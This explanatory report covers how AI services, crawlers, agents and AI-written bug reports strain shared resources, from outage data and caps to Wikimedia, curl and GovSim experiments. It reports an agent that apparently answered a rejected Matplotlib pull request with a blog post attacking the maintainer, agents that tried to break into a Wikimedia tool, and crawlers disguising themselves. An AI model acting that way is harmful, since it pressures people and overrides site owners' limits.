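Ookla, which runs the fault-reporting website Downdetector, analysed US reports from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026. Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). A day when two services had major disruptions counts as two. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

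Ookla counts a day as a major disruption if a service receives more than ten times its own median number of daily reports over all 471 days. Claude had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 196 days into that period. If those were its quietest days, the median is only the 40th lowest of the 275 days that followed, so Ookla was comparing Claude in early 2026 with an unusually quiet day from its period of wider use. The measure is therefore very sensitive to growth, because a service that gains many users can pass the threshold without becoming less reliable for any of them.

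The threshold is much harder to reach for ChatGPT, which already had a large audience. ChatGPT accounted for four of the five days with the most reports in the data, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, yet it had only two days of major disruption in the following quarter. The number of major disruption days is therefore a poor way to rank the services.

Anthropic's API, the interface that other programs use to reach Claude, nevertheless had about 20 hours of disruption in the 90 days to late April. It was available about 99.05 per cent of the time, according to Anthropic status data cited in Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). For a later 90-day period, Notebookcheck reports roughly 13 hours of disruption for Claude and eight for ChatGPT, though these figures may not cover the same parts of each service.

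Neither source shows that demand was to blame. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) lists other possible points of failure, such as the login service, the cloud provider or the network that delivers the pages. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) traced Claude's high error rates on 26 and 27 March to a degraded internal network, although Anthropic was also tightening its peak-hour limits at the time. In April Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that computing power was scarce across the industry, but that Claude Code's recent problems had "specific technical causes".

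Ookla's data cannot show the agents' share of the load either, because Downdetector counts complaints, and an agent does not file one when its request fails at night. Agents could account for a large part of both the load and the failures without appearing in the figures.

### Caps, queues and payment by use

In the example, a cap of 105 tasks a day would cut demand to 10,000. The 950 people working by hand would be unaffected, while the 50 agent owners would lose almost half their tasks. This is why providers can promise that a cap will affect very few subscribers. That promise becomes harder to keep as agents spread, because the cap has to fall to 30 if 200 of the 1,000 subscribers run agents, and to 10 if all of them do. A fixed daily cap also blocks agents at night, when there may be spare capacity.

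A first-come, first-served queue accepts every task, but it hurts light users most. With 14,750 tasks arriving each day, the backlog after one day is 4,750, which takes more than 11 hours to clear. A person at a keyboard will give up, while an agent working overnight can wait. If everyone working by hand gave up and the agents kept sending 200 tasks each, the agents would use all the capacity. An agent that waits for each answer before sending its next request would slow down, but one that works in parallel may not.

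A queue that serves subscribers in turn avoids this. Each person working by hand gets all 5 tasks done, and the agents share the remaining capacity, again completing 105 tasks each. The queue is better than a fixed cap because agents can do more on quiet days. Subscribers can get round either rule by opening a second account.

Charging per task gives heavy users a reason to cut back. If each task cost 10 cents, for example, someone who sends 5 a day would pay $15 a month, and the owner of an agent that sends 200 a day would pay $600. The owner would drop any task worth less than 10 cents, whereas a cap cuts valuable and trivial work alike. Total demand will fall below 10,000 only if there are enough of these low-value tasks. If it doesn't, the provider can raise the price or spend the revenue on chips. However, access then depends on what people can pay, and an agent stuck in a loop runs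 up a bill.

A price per token doesn't prevent a rush at 10 a.m. unless it is higher at that hour. Anthropic doubled usage limits outside peak hours, which worked more like an off-peak fare. This suits agents because much of their work can wait.

Copilot's new plans include credits in the price, so an extra request still costs nothing more until the credits run out. GitHub pools each business's credits so that one employee's unused share doesn't go to waste. The pool is a small commons, which one person's agent can use up by the middle of the month. Administrators can prevent this by setting a budget for each user, a control that GitHub (2026) made generally available on the day the new billing began.

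## Crawlers and the cost of running public websites

A company that sells access to a model can cap or charge its heaviest users, because they have accounts. Most public websites let anyone read a page without an account. The owner pays for every visit and often can't tell who made it. Since about 2024, owners of many such sites have complained of a surge in visits from programs that appear to collect data for AI companies.

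### Who the automated visitors are

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, then follows its links to download more pages. Training crawlers collect text and images that companies use to build models. Search crawlers build the index that a search engine or chatbot later uses to find pages. User-triggered fetchers download a page when a user asks for something that requires it, such as the price of a flight.

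Training and search crawlers usually follow links by fixed rules, so they are not AI agents. A user-triggered fetch comes from an agent if a language model chooses pages as it works through a task, but not if a chatbot just opens a link its user pasted in.

Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, sorts requests from verified AI crawlers by the purpose their operators declare. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), 47.6 per cent of these requests from July to September were for training, 8.3 per cent were for search and 3.7 per cent were user-triggered fetches. Another 38.9 per cent came from crawlers that serve several purposes, and the rest had no declared purpose. Cloudflare has relabelled this data twice since July, which cut the search share for August from 16.5 to 8.4 per cent. The relabelling did not affect the user-triggered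 share, which had doubled in a year.

The data covers only bots that identify themselves. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that much of Wikipedia's apparent gain in readers in May and June 2025, a large part of it in Brazil, came from bots imitating people.

*Content Independence Day, one year on*, a Cloudflare post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, credits "agent traffic" with pushing the non-human share of internet traffic above 50 per cent. Yet bots of every kind made only 35.5 per cent of requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The two figures may count different things. A person's browser also requests the images and scripts on a page, which many bots skip, so people make up a smaller share of requests for pages alone. Even among page requests, most bot traffic is unrelated to AI. PPC Land,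 a marketing news site, reports that in 2025 people made 43.5 per cent of page requests and non-AI bots 47.9 per cent. AI bots other than Google's crawler made 4.2 per cent, by Cloudflare's count. The load that website owners describe is therefore mostly evidence about crawlers, with little about agents.

### Why rare pages cost more

According to Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres. The caching centres store ready-made copies of pages. When someone opens an article, the nearest centre sends its copy if it has one. If it doesn't (a cache miss), the request goes to a main data centre, which supplies the page, and the caching centre keeps a copy for the next reader. This makes popular articles very cheap to serve. But crawlers download everything, including articles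 that nobody nearby has opened for weeks.

Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025), in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, reported that bots made about 35 per cent of page views but at least 65 per cent of the most resource-intensive traffic. A modest difference in cache miss rates is enough to explain this. Suppose people make 65 of every 100 page views and miss the cache 5 per cent of the time, while bots make 35 and miss it 17 per cent of the time. People then cause 3.25 misses and bots cause 5.95, so bots account for about 65 per cent of the total.

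The 5 per cent is invented, but any pair of miss rates gives the same split if bots' requests miss the cache about 3.4 times as often as people's. If bot traffic then doubled, page views would rise by 35 per cent and the work of the main data centres by 65 per cent. This assumes that every miss takes the same amount of work and that both of Wikimedia's percentages cover the same traffic.

Crawlers can also increase the work a server does for other visitors. A cache has limited space, and many caches discard whichever page has gone longest without a request. A crawler that downloads thousands of rare pages can therefore push out pages that readers are about to want. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites an experiment in which a cache's miss rate doubled when AI traffic made up a quarter of requests, and tripled when it made up all of them. If neither kind of traffic had affected the other, the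 miss rate at a quarter would have been 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3, or 1.5 times the original. The higher observed rate suggests that AI requests crowded out other pages, though they may also have missed more often themselves when they shared the cache.

Cloudflare and ETH Zurich have proposed separate caches for people and AI, according to InfoQ (2026). They also suggest testing caches that discard the least frequently requested page, so that a page read once doesn't displace a popular one. *Beyond Bot Labels* (2026) notes that some crawlers can help readers by returning to popular pages and leaving fresh copies in the cache. It replays a site's traffic log and attributes each avoidable cache miss to the visitor that last pushed the page out, regardless of how that visitor identifies itself.

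Crawlers also raise costs by downloading images and video. Mueller and colleagues found that the bandwidth Wikimedia used for multimedia downloads had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because programs were copying images for AI models. In later summaries, Wikimedia described this as a 50 per cent rise in its total bandwidth, which Mueller and colleagues' post does not support.

This growth in crawler traffic took up some of Wikimedia's spare capacity, leaving less room for surges in human traffic. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people watched a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and Wikimedia's network traffic doubled. A few of its internet connections were full for about an hour, and pages loaded slowly for some readers.

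### Read the Docs, SourceHut and what followed

In May 2024, one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes of compressed pages from Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software. The bandwidth cost over $5,000, according to Read the Docs' *AI crawlers need to be more respectful* (2024). One file given as an example was 5.9 megabytes and had not changed since 2021. If every file were that size, 73 terabytes would be about 12 million downloads, or between four and five per second for a month.

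The crawler had a bug that made it download the same files repeatedly. It also never checked whether a file had changed since its last visit, which the server can confirm without sending the file. Read the Docs also had a fault, an old link that let the crawler bypass the cache. The crawler's owner later covered the cost. The famous figure therefore describes one broken program and is weak evidence of what a large population of ordinary crawlers does. A better indication is the 75 per cent fall in download traffic, from about 800 to 200 gigabytes a day, when Read the Docs blocked every bot that Cloudflare identified as an AI crawler.

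In *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*, DeVault (2025), the founder of the small code-hosting site SourceHut, reported dozens of brief outages a week. He was spending between a fifth and all of his working time dealing with crawlers. They requested pages that take a lot of computation to produce, such as "blame" pages, which show who last changed each line of a file. A project with 1,000 files and 10,000 commits could have up to 10 million of these. Caching helps little because few of them have been requested before.

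The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, mostly on home internet connections, and no address sent more than one request in any period that DeVault measured. He blamed companies that train language models. That is plausible, but he named no operator, and traffic disguised this way is hard to attribute as well as to block.

SourceHut (2026) was still reporting outages from crawlers in August 2026. It also decided to bar new projects made with generative AI, partly because they push code often and waste time on its testing machines, although it gave more weight to political and ethical reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), a notice from March, called the load "unsustainable" and said that about a third of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces came from clients that did not identify themselves. The Museums Association's *Sector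 warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026) reported that University of Edinburgh researchers consulted 115 people in the cultural heritage sector and found strain that was in some cases comparable to a cyberattack.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes AI agents that the foundation believes OpenAI operated. The agents made millions of requests to Wikimedia's programming interfaces, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches a database of facts. Wikimedia thinks this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. Some of the agents also tried to break into a note-taking tool, but the queries would have put the same load on the service without the attempted break-in.

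### Keeping crawlers out

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the pages that particular crawlers should not fetch, but nothing enforces it. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance among AI bots and another that found that the major AI crawlers generally obeyed the file. But *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites evidence that crawlers obey strict instructions less often than lenient ones, and *Fetch, Read, Reuse* cites evidence that AI search crawlers rarely check the file. These findings may differ because the well-known companies comply more than the rest, though they don't always comply. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that in August 2025 Cloudflare documented that Perplexity, an AI search company, was fetching pages under undeclared names from sites that had refused its declared crawler.

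Site owners can face a bad choice even when a crawler follows their instructions. Weiss and colleagues complain that Google uses one crawler for both search and AI, so a site can't easily refuse AI use without losing visitors from search. Cloudflare gains from this complaint because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging for their access, but the large share of mixed-purpose crawling in its data suggests that the problem is real.

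Blocking by address works against a crawler that uses few addresses. But if 30,000 addresses each send one request a minute, the site receives 500 requests a second, and a limit of two a minute per address stops none of them. A stricter limit would mostly catch people, especially in offices and universities where hundreds share an address. Blocking all of Brazil could have kept many of the disguised bots of 2025 off Wikipedia, but it would also have blocked every reader there. DeVault admitted that SourceHut's defences already affected many real users.

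Proof-of-work puzzles make each visitor's browser do a small calculation before the page loads. In a typical design, the server sends the browser a random text. The browser combines the text with a number, runs them through a standard scrambling function, and tries new numbers until the result starts with, say, four zeros. Each digit of the result has 16 possible values, so this takes 16⁴ = 65,536 attempts on average, while the server can check the answer in one.

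DeVault (2025), in *You cannot have our user's data*, announced that SourceHut had put such a tool, Anubis, in front of parts of its site. If the puzzle takes one second and earns a pass that lasts a week, a reader spends one second a week on it. A crawler that sends a million requests from a million addresses has to solve a million puzzles, which takes about 278 hours of processor time, or $14 at 5 cents an hour. A rich company could easily afford this, so the puzzle probably works mainly against crawlers that can't run the code, and an agent that works through an ordinary browser may pass anyway. The puzzle also shuts out people who have turned JavaScript off and slows down those with old phones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warns against using such tests without careful thought because they can harm privacy and usability.

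Many owners end up paying a company such as Cloudflare to do the filtering. The Edinburgh researchers object that this puts another private intermediary between the public and its cultural heritage.

### Payment and bulk data

Under paid crawling, a site admits a crawler if the crawler's operator pays. A price that covered only bandwidth could be very low. At Read the Docs, $5,000 for about 12 million downloads comes to 0.04 cents each, so a researcher who took 100,000 such files would owe about $40. A licence fee for the content could be much higher, because the owner can charge whatever a rich buyer will pay. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The Edinburgh researchers recommend payments that cover infrastructure rather than only licensing content. Under either arrangement, a site earns nothing from a crawler that disguises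 itself as a reader.

Wikimedia sells high-volume access to its content through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. *Mining the commons* calls these deals "uncomfortably close to enclosure", the historical fencing-off of common land for private gain. Wikimedia responds that its content stays free and that it charges only for the infrastructure. That argument holds as long as people who can't pay still have a practical way to copy the content.

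Wikimedia publishes Wikipedia's text in dumps, large files that anyone can download once instead of requesting millions of pages. But HaeB, a volunteer on Wikipedia's community newspaper, commented on Müller and colleagues' post that Wikimedia had published no dump of its images for over a decade. People who wanted all the images could not get them without making a huge number of requests. Müller replied that crawlers also take material already available in dumps, since their operators prefer a tool that works on every site. Both are probably right, so an image dump would help careful users more than it would reduce the load.

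In April 2025 Wikimedia asked bots to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. At that speed, copying all 144 million files would take almost a year and a half, even if they averaged only one megabyte, which is small for a photograph.

EFF suggests that AI companies could get data from shared providers instead of each crawling every site. In 2024, Read the Docs offered to build a service that would show crawlers which files had changed, but no AI company had contacted it except in reply to a complaint.

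### Whether closing sites depletes the open web

Search engines also use crawling to find pages, and the Internet Archive uses it to preserve them. Tori Noble of EFF, writing for Techdirt in June 2026, says it is also used by journalists, researchers who look for security flaws or discrimination, and shoppers who compare prices. These users suffer when site owners block all automated visitors. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* quotes Shayne Longpre, who expects academics and journalists to lose access while rich AI companies buy licences. Blocking can also do the most harm to users whose crawlers identify themselves honestly, because disguised crawlers may still get in.

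Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the site that distributes the Linux kernel, has listed "overscraping" alongside overfishing and overgrazing. Copying an article doesn't use it up, so the comparison doesn't hold literally, but the supply of open pages could shrink if owners close their sites or people stop contributing to them.

There is some evidence that owners are closing their sites. According to *terms.txt*, robots.txt restrictions on AI crawlers were almost unknown in April 2023, but a year later they covered more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites in a group of training datasets. But many of those owners may have objected to the use of their work rather than the load on their servers, and the restrictions still let people read the pages.

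There is less evidence about contributors. After Wikimedia removed the disguised bots from its 2025 figures, human page views were roughly 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024 (FlowingData, 2025). Wikimedia attributes the fall to social media and to AI answers that make a visit unnecessary, and both would reduce visits even if crawlers cost nothing to serve. Fewer readers may well mean fewer editors, but page views don't measure that.

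A site that blocks crawlers can reopen to them within a day, faster than an empty lake could recover. But the historical record can be left with permanent gaps, because if a page changes or disappears while archives can't reach it, lifting the block later won't bring back the old version.

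## Machine-written reports and the time of open-source maintainers

Open-source projects can't add reviewers as easily as GitHub can add servers when agents send more traffic. These projects let strangers report bugs and propose changes, and rely on a few maintainers, many of them volunteers, to check the submissions. The maintainers' time is a common-pool resource, because anyone can make a claim on it and an hour spent on one submission can't be spent on another.

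The effort of contributing used to limit how many of these claims maintainers received. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, contributors in the era of mailing lists had to learn a project's customs, format a change correctly and explain why it mattered. That filtered out people with little interest in the project, though it also kept out some who could have helped. An AI tool can now write a plausible report or code change in seconds, but checking one takes as much work as before.

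Suppose a project pays $500 for each real security flaw, and a report has a 1 per cent chance of being right, so sending one earns $5 on average. Few people would spend a day writing a report for that, but someone who pays a model 50 cents to write it makes an average profit of $4.50. If a maintainer needs two hours to reject each false report, the project spends an average of 198 hours on false reports for every real one. Like Hardin's herder, the sender keeps the gain while others bear almost all of the harm.

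### curl and the end of its bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, describes in *Scrutinize our assessments* how the team handles a report. A maintainer first decides whether it describes a vulnerability at all, then how severe it is, and the team then fixes the flaw and writes a public advisory.

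curl used to pay for confirmed vulnerabilities, and by 2025 it was receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Stenberg tried several defences, according to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming worked a little better. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying, which Stenberg hoped would remove some of the incentive, as etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* reported. Stenberg believed that sloppy reports affected curl more than the average open-source project, so this part of its experience may be an extreme case.

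The number of reports then fell sharply. But curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a platform for security reports, to GitHub, and Stenberg wondered whether senders hadn't found the new address. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without offering a reward, and reports soon arrived faster than ever.

The reports were also much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15 to 16 per cent, at or slightly above its level in 2024, before the flood of AI-written reports. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use. About another 43 per cent of the reports curl received in 2026 described ordinary bugs with no security risk, so more than half identified a real bug of some kind. Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless senders, but AI tools were improving over the same months, and the curl figures can't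 separate the two effects.

In an informal poll, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026). Most of these reports seem to have come from people using AI tools, so they are better evidence of what happens when reports become easy to write than of what agents do on their own.

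### How a queue fills up

Suppose one maintainer can finish 10 reports a week on average and takes them in order of arrival. Reports arrive independently at an average rate of λ a week, and review times vary at random (in the standard model, they follow an exponential distribution). Let W be the average time from a report's arrival to its completion. While one report waits and goes through review, λW others arrive on average, and they are still there when it leaves. If the backlog is steady, a new report therefore also finds λW ahead of it. The maintainer needs a tenth of a week for each of those and for the new one, so

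W = (λW + 1)/10, which gives W = 1/(10 − λ)

At 8 reports a week, W is half a week. At 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, W is two weeks, which is four times as long. At 10 or more, the backlog grows without limit. A maintainer who receives 12 a week will be about 104 reports behind after a year.

This example still understates the problem, because it assumes that reports arrive independently. In May, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*, a message to a mailing list, described 18 new reports arriving within 24 hours, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. If reports came independently at 1.5 a day, fewer than one day in a trillion would have that many. One person may have sent a batch, or several people may have tried the same new tool. A maintainer who can finish 10 reports a week and normally receives 8 can handle only two extra a week, so a burst of 18 would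 take about nine weeks to clear.

AI-assisted searching makes reports bunch together for at least two reasons. People with similar tools find the same flaws, so curl receives detailed duplicates. Stenberg also says that whenever curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and their fixes, many people run the fixes through their models to look for similar mistakes. This creates a feedback loop, because fixing reported vulnerabilities helps to bring in more reports.

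### Why better reports take more time

A maintainer only has to check and reject a false report, but a real vulnerability also needs a patch, a search for the versions it affects, an advisory, and discussion with the person who found it. Suppose a false report takes 2 hours, an ordinary bug 4 and a vulnerability 12. If one report in 20 describes a vulnerability and the rest are false, the average is 2.5 hours, and a maintainer can finish 16 reports in a 40-hour week. With roughly curl's proportions in 2026 (15 per cent vulnerabilities, 43 per cent ordinary bugs and 42 per cent neither), the average rises to about 4.4 hours and the maintainer can finish only nine. These hours are invented, but as long as real problems take longer to handle than false reports, a project can handle fewer reports when a larger share of them describe real problems.

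This work makes the software safer, unlike the hours spent on nonsense reports. In April Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, and by November it had confirmed 81. Most were minor. The June release fixed 18, a record for curl at the time, and SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* lists none of them above medium severity. But in September a researcher at Anthropic, using the company's scanner, reported a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. curl brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

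curl can't simply ignore the minor ones. Confirmed vulnerabilities receive a number in CVE, an international register, and if curl refuses to issue one, the reporter can appeal. One such appeal, over a bug that curl considered harmless, began in February and ended in curl's favour on 24 June, after the appeal body had asked for the same explanation three times. Every new number also prompts security teams around the world to check and update their systems. Stenberg points out that curl's maintainers don't bear this cost, which makes it another externality.

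Maintainers' capacity can also shrink. Stenberg wrote in May that he was working more than ever and might soon have to cut his hours. In the queue example, if a maintainer who receives 9.5 reports a week starts finishing 9 a week instead of 10, the two-week wait becomes a backlog that keeps growing.

### Pull requests from agents

In February 2026 an account opened a pull request proposing a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. The request responded to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use to mark work suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. Willison (2026) concluded that the account appeared to run on OpenClaw and to be acting autonomously, while Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports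 only that the agent allegedly wrote the post. According to Axios, Matplotlib was not accepting submissions from AI.

One unwanted pull request is a small burden, but many agents searching for easy tasks may find the same labels and could take the tasks that maintainers had set aside for newcomers. Maintainers of smaller projects told Axios they feared becoming the next target.

That month, GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people with permission to change the project's code (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, it added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once, with exemptions for trusted contributors (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Later that month, projects could also restrict bug reports to collaborators (Visual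 Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026). Since August, an organisation has been able to apply one pull request cap to all its projects (GitHub, *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's cap, so running ten agents doesn't raise the limit. If the cap is two, someone with two open pull requests must wait for a decision or withdraw one before sending a third. This can slow senders to roughly the reviewers' pace. But 1,000 people who each send one pull request never reach the cap, just as a crawler that uses thousands of addresses can stay under a per-address limit. A project's cap also doesn't stop an agent that sends one pull request to each of several hundred projects. GitHub says it is exploring ways to catch this.

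GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes maintainers who welcome the limits. One, from AutoGPT, says the limits made his team want to review again. Another, from the software installer Homebrew, says enthusiastic users were sending large numbers of near-identical changes before AI made the problem worse. These are testimonials for a product, and GitHub doesn't give figures for review times or the share of agent-written changes that projects accept.

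### Whom the remedies shut out

Removing a reward discourages people who send weak reports for money, but it also discourages skilled researchers who need to be paid. People who want credit or want to advertise a security tool still have a reason to send reports, and curl received its record volumes of reports after it had stopped paying for them.

A deposit would restore a cost to the sender without removing the reward. If senders lose $10 for each false report, someone who sends a report with a 1 per cent chance of earning $500 loses $4.90 on average, not counting the cost of writing it. With a 50 per cent chance, the sender gains $245 on average. But if there is no bounty, even a sender with a 50 per cent chance of being right loses $5 on average. A deposit also shuts out people who can't spare the money or have no way to pay online. It would therefore work better for projects that pay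 rewards than for those that depend on goodwill.

Reputation systems exclude newcomers. Vouch, an experimental system by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, requires a trusted maintainer to vouch for contributors before they can take part. Stenberg says that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported to it before, so requiring a track record would turn away most senders, including many with real findings. GitHub is considering automatic signs of trust, such as an earlier accepted change or the age of an account, though anyone willing to wait can easily fake the second.

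AI triage, in which a model sorts submissions before a person sees them, shuts out anyone whose submission it wrongly rejects. The OpenClaw project received so many pull requests that its maintainers built their own bots to fight spam. Triage helps most when most submissions are bad. In the example with one real report in 20, rejecting false reports takes 76 per cent of the maintainer's time, and a perfect filter would save all of that 76 per cent. With curl's later proportions, false reports take only 19 per cent, so the same filter would leave the maintainer with about four-fifths of the work.

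The most drastic remedy is to stop accepting reports. In July curl refused all vulnerability reports except those from customers with paid support contracts, who kept full service. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, says that the maintainers rested and finally reviewed changes that had been waiting. No emergency arose, though he could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited. If someone had found the September flaw in July, their report would have had to wait up to a month.

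Since 26 October, by contrast, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that anyone can help assess and fix them. This excludes nobody, but it gives attackers a little more time to exploit these flaws. Stenberg thinks more people may share the work, but he doesn't expect each report to take less of it.

### AI as a source of reviewing capacity

The same technology can also help maintainers. Stenberg wrote in May that AI scanners had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over eight to ten months. Bots also comment on the project's pull requests, and he says they regularly catch mistakes that people would have missed. But he uses them alongside human reviewers, and they mostly check curl's own code rather than strangers' claims about it.

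Models have been less reliable at judging how serious a problem is. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at the project's request. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the flaw it described. curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why so few were confirmed. The scanner still found 41 real problems, but people had to sort them. Some of its suggested patches were almost right, though most of the fixes needed human work.

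Senders could use their tools to save maintainers more time. Stenberg asks reporters for a patch and a reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw. A model can often write both, so this requirement does little to restore the effort that sending a report once took, but a maintainer can run a script in less time than it takes to work through a long argument. He also asks for a first paragraph written by a person, because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably hasn't understood it.

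The overload may ease once few undiscovered flaws remain. In May Stenberg noted that new bugs in curl were slowly becoming harder to find. Others have suggested that discoveries will level off within a few years, as they did with fuzzing, an older method that feeds programs random input. But each new feature or fix can introduce more flaws, and discoveries showed no sign of levelling off by October, when curl prepared a release that would fix 22 vulnerabilities.

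## Experiments in which language models share a limited resource

It is hard to tell how much of the year's strain on curl came from AI-written reports, or how much of GitHub's strain in August came from coding agents, because nobody can rerun those periods without them. In a simulation, researchers can change one thing at a time. Since 2024, they have given language models an imaginary lake, power reserve or pot of money to share, and recorded whether it lasted. Most of these agents do much less than a coding agent, in that they read a description of the situation, choose how much to take and sometimes talk to one another.

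### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share one resource for up to twelve months. In the fishery version, the resource is a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The program carries out all five decisions at once and publishes each agent's catch, and the agents then discuss the situation in ordinary language. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but describe sheep on a pasture and factories that pollute a river.

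If h is the stock before fishing and x is the total catch, next month's stock is 2(h − x), capped at 100 tons. The stock holds steady or grows as long as x is at most h/2. The group can therefore take 50 tons a month from a full lake, or 10 tons each, without shrinking the stock.

Suppose each agent takes 12 tons a month. The total catch is 60 tons, so 40 remain and double to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 are left, and they empty the lake. Each agent has caught 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 tons, whereas taking 10 a month for a year would have given each of them 120.

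Much smaller mistakes also empty the lake, because the shortfall doubles along with the fish. If the group takes 51 tons each month instead of the sustainable 50, the stock goes from 100 to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38, and the lake is empty in the sixth month. Correcting early means giving up only a little of the catch. At 80 tons, one month at 6 tons each leaves 50, which double to 100. The agents have to notice the decline and cut back together, even though each would do better, at least that month, if only the others cut back.

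Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three versions. Only five of the thirteen models in their main comparison ever kept a resource going for the full year:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Survival rate | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 40.0% | 6.6 |
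| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | none | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These are results from 2024, and every model in the table has since had several successors.

### What discussion and one added sentence changed

Piatti and colleagues also ran the four longest-surviving models without the monthly discussion, and overuse rose by 22 per cent. In the runs with discussion, more than half of what the agents said was negotiation, and they often agreed on a limit at or below the safe one. Only about 1 per cent was excuses or punishment.

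However, the measure of overuse is coarse. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, points out that it counts a catch as overuse only if one agent takes more than the whole group safely could. Five agents who take 12 tons each would empty the lake, but none of their catches would count as overuse. The 22 per cent figure therefore reflects very large catches by single agents better than the small excesses that are enough to ruin a lake.

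In another test, Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the following month. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where people judge whether an action is acceptable by asking "what if everybody did that?" Groups with this warning survived four months longer on average and collected 29 more units of the resource.

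*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of the prompt, which includes the safe limit for the current stock. The prompt therefore raised a moral question and also spared the agents from calculating the limit. Either might have caused the improvement, and testing a prompt that asks the question without giving the number would help to separate the two effects.

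Many of these models needed help with the arithmetic. When Piatti and colleagues asked them to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going for longer. But stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so this correlation doesn't prove that bad arithmetic caused the overfishing.

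### A power reserve that could have lasted

When a group depletes a shared resource, it may be that no group could have done better. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Draining the Energy Commons* by calculating what other ways of using their resource would have achieved. Four copies of one model played households that have spare solar power by day and need electricity at night. After using its own surplus, each household still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours a night (11 for the group), which it could take from a shared reserve. The reserve held 60 kilowatt-hours and refilled fastest when half full. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken. They were told to keep their own electricity supply going and warned that heavy use could leave less for everyone later.

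The three models were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, each run ten times at each of four refill rates. When the reserve could replace 13.75 or 11 kilowatt-hours a round, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. At 10 kilowatt-hours, all three drew it below half full. At 9.17, they emptied or nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs, typically between rounds 14 and 20 of 24.

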